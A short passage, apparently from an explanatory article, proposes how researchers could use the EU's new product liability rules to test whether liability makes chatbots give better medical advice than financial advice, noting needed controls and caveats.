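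The EU's new product liability rules could provide a better test, because they cover physical injury but not purely financial losses. Researchers could ask a chatbot the same medical and financial questions before and after the rules take effect, and see whether the medical answers improve more. They would also need to ask other questions on which developers' liability hasn't changed, because medical answers might be improving faster anyway. Many developers sell the same model everywhere, so comparing Europe with the United States might not reveal much. Until a court decides whether wrong advice counts as a defect, developers may not act as though the rules cover it.
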